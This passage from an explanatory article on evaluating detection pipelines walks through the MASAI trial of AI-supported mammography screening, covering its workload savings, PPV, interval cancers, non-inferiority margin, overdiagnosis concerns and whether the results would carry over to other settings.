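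Agreement between reviewers is also hard to interpret. It might fall because the cases have become harder or the rules less clear, and it might rise because training has improved or because the second reviewer has started to copy the first. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In the running example, two independent reviewers would agree on about 77% of the 1,310 cases in the queue. If engineers removed the second test and sent all 10,890 flags to the same two reviewers, agreement would rise to 89%, because the reviewers agree more often on harmless cases than on real ones.

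Successful appeals reveal only the wrong confirmations that people contest. If one in five of the 25 wrongly confirmed people appealed and won, there would be five successful appeals. An increase to ten could mean that the reviewer is making more mistakes or that appealing has become easier, but with numbers this small it could also be chance. A low count is poor evidence of accuracy if people don't know about the decision or have given up on appealing.

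Managers should also calculate each figure for separate groups, because an average can stay constant while one group's results get much worse. If a tenth of the harmless cases belong to a group with a false-positive rate of 3%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.78%, the overall rate is still 1%. If the base rate and sensitivity are the same for everyone, the PPV is 2.9% in that group and 10.4% elsewhere. Auditors can detect this difference in the detector's 9,990 wrong flags, but the reviewer's 25 wrong confirmations are too few to compare groups.

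### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial of the whole pipeline shows how people behave once the stages are put together, which separate measurements of each stage don't show. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures for reading their mammograms.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists looked at the marks after reading the image without them. In both groups, radiologists could discuss difficult cases at a meeting, and people made the final decision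 on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published an interim report on the first 80,033 women in 2023. The results in the AI group depended heavily on the score:

| AI score | Readers | Women screened | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
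| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 50% |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 17% |
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 2.3% |

The AI gave its highest score to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Overall, 28.3% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer (95% interval 25.3% to 31.5%), compared with 24.8% in the control group (21.9% to 28.0%). Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings with AI. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 readings an hour.

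The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the program's score, although this could encourage them to defer to it. They hoped that the prevalence effect would reduce false alarms when scores were low and missed cancers when they were high. Radiologists didn't simply obey the program. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 39% of these women over the whole trial. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether low scores led radiologists to overlook cancers.

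### Interval cancers in the trial

The interim report could not answer that question because of verification bias. Only recalled women had the tests that can confirm a cancer, about 2% of the total. The researchers therefore followed all the women for two years and counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the outcome, and the other figures below come from Hernström and colleagues' analysis of the full trial:

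| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |

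The trial was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so the new procedure met the criterion for non-inferiority.

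In this programme, AI-supported reading probably doesn't increase interval cancers by as much as a fifth, but the data don't show that it reduces them, because the confidence interval includes 1. The results are compatible with anything from about 33 fewer interval cancers than the control group's 93 to about 17 more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless stated that the AI procedure reduces later diagnoses by 12%. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026).

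A company could run a similar trial by randomly dividing the running example's million cases between an old pipeline and a new one. If both missed 352 real cases per million, each half would contain about 176 misses, and the 95% interval for the ratio of new to old misses would run from about 0.81 to 1.23. A million cases would therefore be slightly too few to rule out a 20% increase in misses, even if follow-up revealed every miss.

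### The objection about overdiagnosis

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. With 338 cancers found and the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78%.

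Finding those extra cancers helps patients only if the cancers would have caused harm. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates of how common it is in breast screening that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. A laboratory can confirm that a sample is cancer but can't tell whether that cancer would ever have caused harm, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a true positive and raises the PPV.

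Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, raised this concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography*. He pointed to the increase in cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which never spread. medwireNews reports that Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti raised the same issue in a comment published with the interim results.

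The full trial gives mixed evidence on whether the additional cancers were harmless. Radiologists in the intervention group found 68 cancers confined to the ducts or lobules, compared with 45 in the control group. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. But low-grade cancers confined to the ducts did not increase, with three in each group, while high-grade ones increased from 20 to 32. The intervention group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group.

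An expert panel argued in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosed invasive cancers would also tend to be small and not to have spread, which weakens this argument.

Two randomised groups of almost equal size should have had nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group by the end of follow-up. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that, without AI, would have been found after the two years or never. If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer than the control group at later screening rounds. If it doesn't, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.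 In the worst case, all 76 were harmless. Excluding them leaves 262 cancers from the AI group's 1,110 recalls, a PPV of 24%, slightly below the control group's 25.5%.

### Would it work elsewhere?

Radiologists at a single hospital unit in Malmö, most with more than five years' experience, read all the mammograms, using one make of scanner and one version of one AI program. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity and have reported on only one round of screening.

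The comparison also depends on what the AI procedure replaced. In Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026), the radiologist Amy Patel notes that one person usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so AI couldn't save work there by replacing a second reader. American clinics also start from a very different recall threshold. In Ho and colleagues' data, 8.2% of annual digital examinations led to a false-positive recall, compared with about 1.5% in Sweden. In countries where two radiologists judge separately, the control procedure might do better than it did in Malmö, where the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion.

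*AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload by third* (Pickover, 2026) reports on two British trials, one of which found that AI could increase detection by 10.4%. This is a much smaller increase than the 29% found in MASAI.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. The Norwegian researchers compared that version with version 2.1 on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had already found would see a clear improvement, but wouldn't learn that the new version was no better at picking out the ones they had missed.
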